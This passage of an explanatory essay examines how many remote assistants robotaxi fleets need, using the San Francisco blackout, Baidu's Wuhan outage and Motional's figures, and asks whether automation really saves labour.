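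Now suppose 300 of the cars are in a blackout and need confirmation at every dark traffic light. After each answer, a car drives for three minutes before it reaches the next dark light. Helping every car without a wait would take 75 assistants, because each car would be receiving help for one minute in every four. The 15 on duty can answer only 15 requests a minute, even if they ignore the rest of the fleet, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving, one receiving help and 16 waiting.

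| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that may need help | 600 | 300 |
| Assistants needed on average | 10 | 75 |
| Assistants on duty | 15 | 15 |
| Average wait per request | About 1 second | About 16 minutes |

A larger fleet may be even less prepared. When cars request help independently, their busy and quiet moments tend to offset each other, so a company with 6,000 cars would need only about 115 assistants, instead of 150, to keep waits as rare. Managers might reasonably see the other 35 as a waste of money, but a blackout affecting half of that fleet would require 750 assistants.

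Employing enough assistants for the worst evening would leave most of them idle on every other evening. Waymo has tried to prevent the requests instead. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. These changes should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or a flood could produce thousands of requests about other problems.

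Stanford CIS also noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Assistants who handle each car separately may not see which one has to move first, so having more assistants that evening might have brought faster answers without clearing the junction.

A car can also fall back on a safe action when nobody answers. Aurora told the senator that its trucks would pull off the freeway in that case. This removes the need for a quick answer as long as there is somewhere to stop, but a city street may not have room for dozens of cars to pull over.

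As in San Francisco's blackout, many robotaxis needed help at once in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Gioino (2026) reported that more than a hundred of Baidu's cars stopped at the same time, some of them on elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Unlike in San Francisco, the traffic lights were working and the fault was in the company's own system.

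### Whether machines need less help as they improve

Waymo told the senator that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no figures. Motional, another robotaxi company, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026, after its cars became better at changing lanes and going around obstacles.

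The cars probably need less help with obstacles, but Motional's percentages do not show how much less help they need overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 about obstacles and ten about other things. Two different outcomes would fit the percentages. If the other ten stayed the same, the total has fallen to about 11, but if the total is still 100, interactions about other things have risen from ten to 94.

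A company may need more assistants even if its vehicles need less help per mile. A fleet that drives ten times as far with half as many requests for help per mile produces five times as many requests. The number of assistants can therefore grow for years while people do a smaller share of the work.

Software development has a similar measurement problem. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. The figure is strong evidence that the lab's engineers were still involved in most of the work, but it counts a change that took one sentence of guidance the same as one that took a day. If AI cut the average human time per change from four hours to 30 minutes, the figure could stay at 88%. If the lab then made eight times as many changes, its engineers would be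 as busy as before.

To find out whether people are doing a smaller share of the work, researchers would need the hours of human work per mile or per finished program, measured the same way over several years. Those hours would have to include maintenance and repairs as well as remote help. The robotaxi companies could calculate such figures from their own records, but they treat much of this information as a trade secret.

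### What companies save by moving people

Automation can save labour, although the substitution myth is sometimes taken to mean that it doesn't. If a human taxi driver completes two rides an hour, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would take 200,000 hours, or about 1,190 drivers on duty at any moment. Waymo's 70 remote assistants are about 6% of that number.

The assistants are only a small part of the staff who support the cars. Waymo also relies on mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and drivers who test its technology. An ordinary taxi service needs mechanics too, but its drivers often clean, refuel and look after the cars. At two rides an hour, Waymo would lose its saving in labour only if it needed about 1,100 more support staff on duty than an ordinary service. It probably doesn't, but its published figures are too incomplete to rule this out.

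Changes that save a company money can hurt drivers. About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines, and some of the new local jobs require trade skills that a taxi driver may not have. Aurora has trained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants, but one assistant can support many trucks, so not every driver can have such a job.

Moving operators out of a vehicle can also save lives, even when it saves no labour. If an enemy shoots down a drone, no crew dies with it, however many people it takes to keep the drone flying. Waymo's low rate of injuries would be just as valuable to other road users if the company employed as many people as an ordinary taxi service.

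People who work on a machine before it sets out also have more time to correct mistakes. A mechanic who is unsure about a brake can keep the car in the depot overnight, while a driver who notices the problem on the road may have only seconds. But as the school bus violations showed, one fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet. Companies therefore have to keep enough skilled people to test updates and plan for emergencies, even when the cars need little help day to day.
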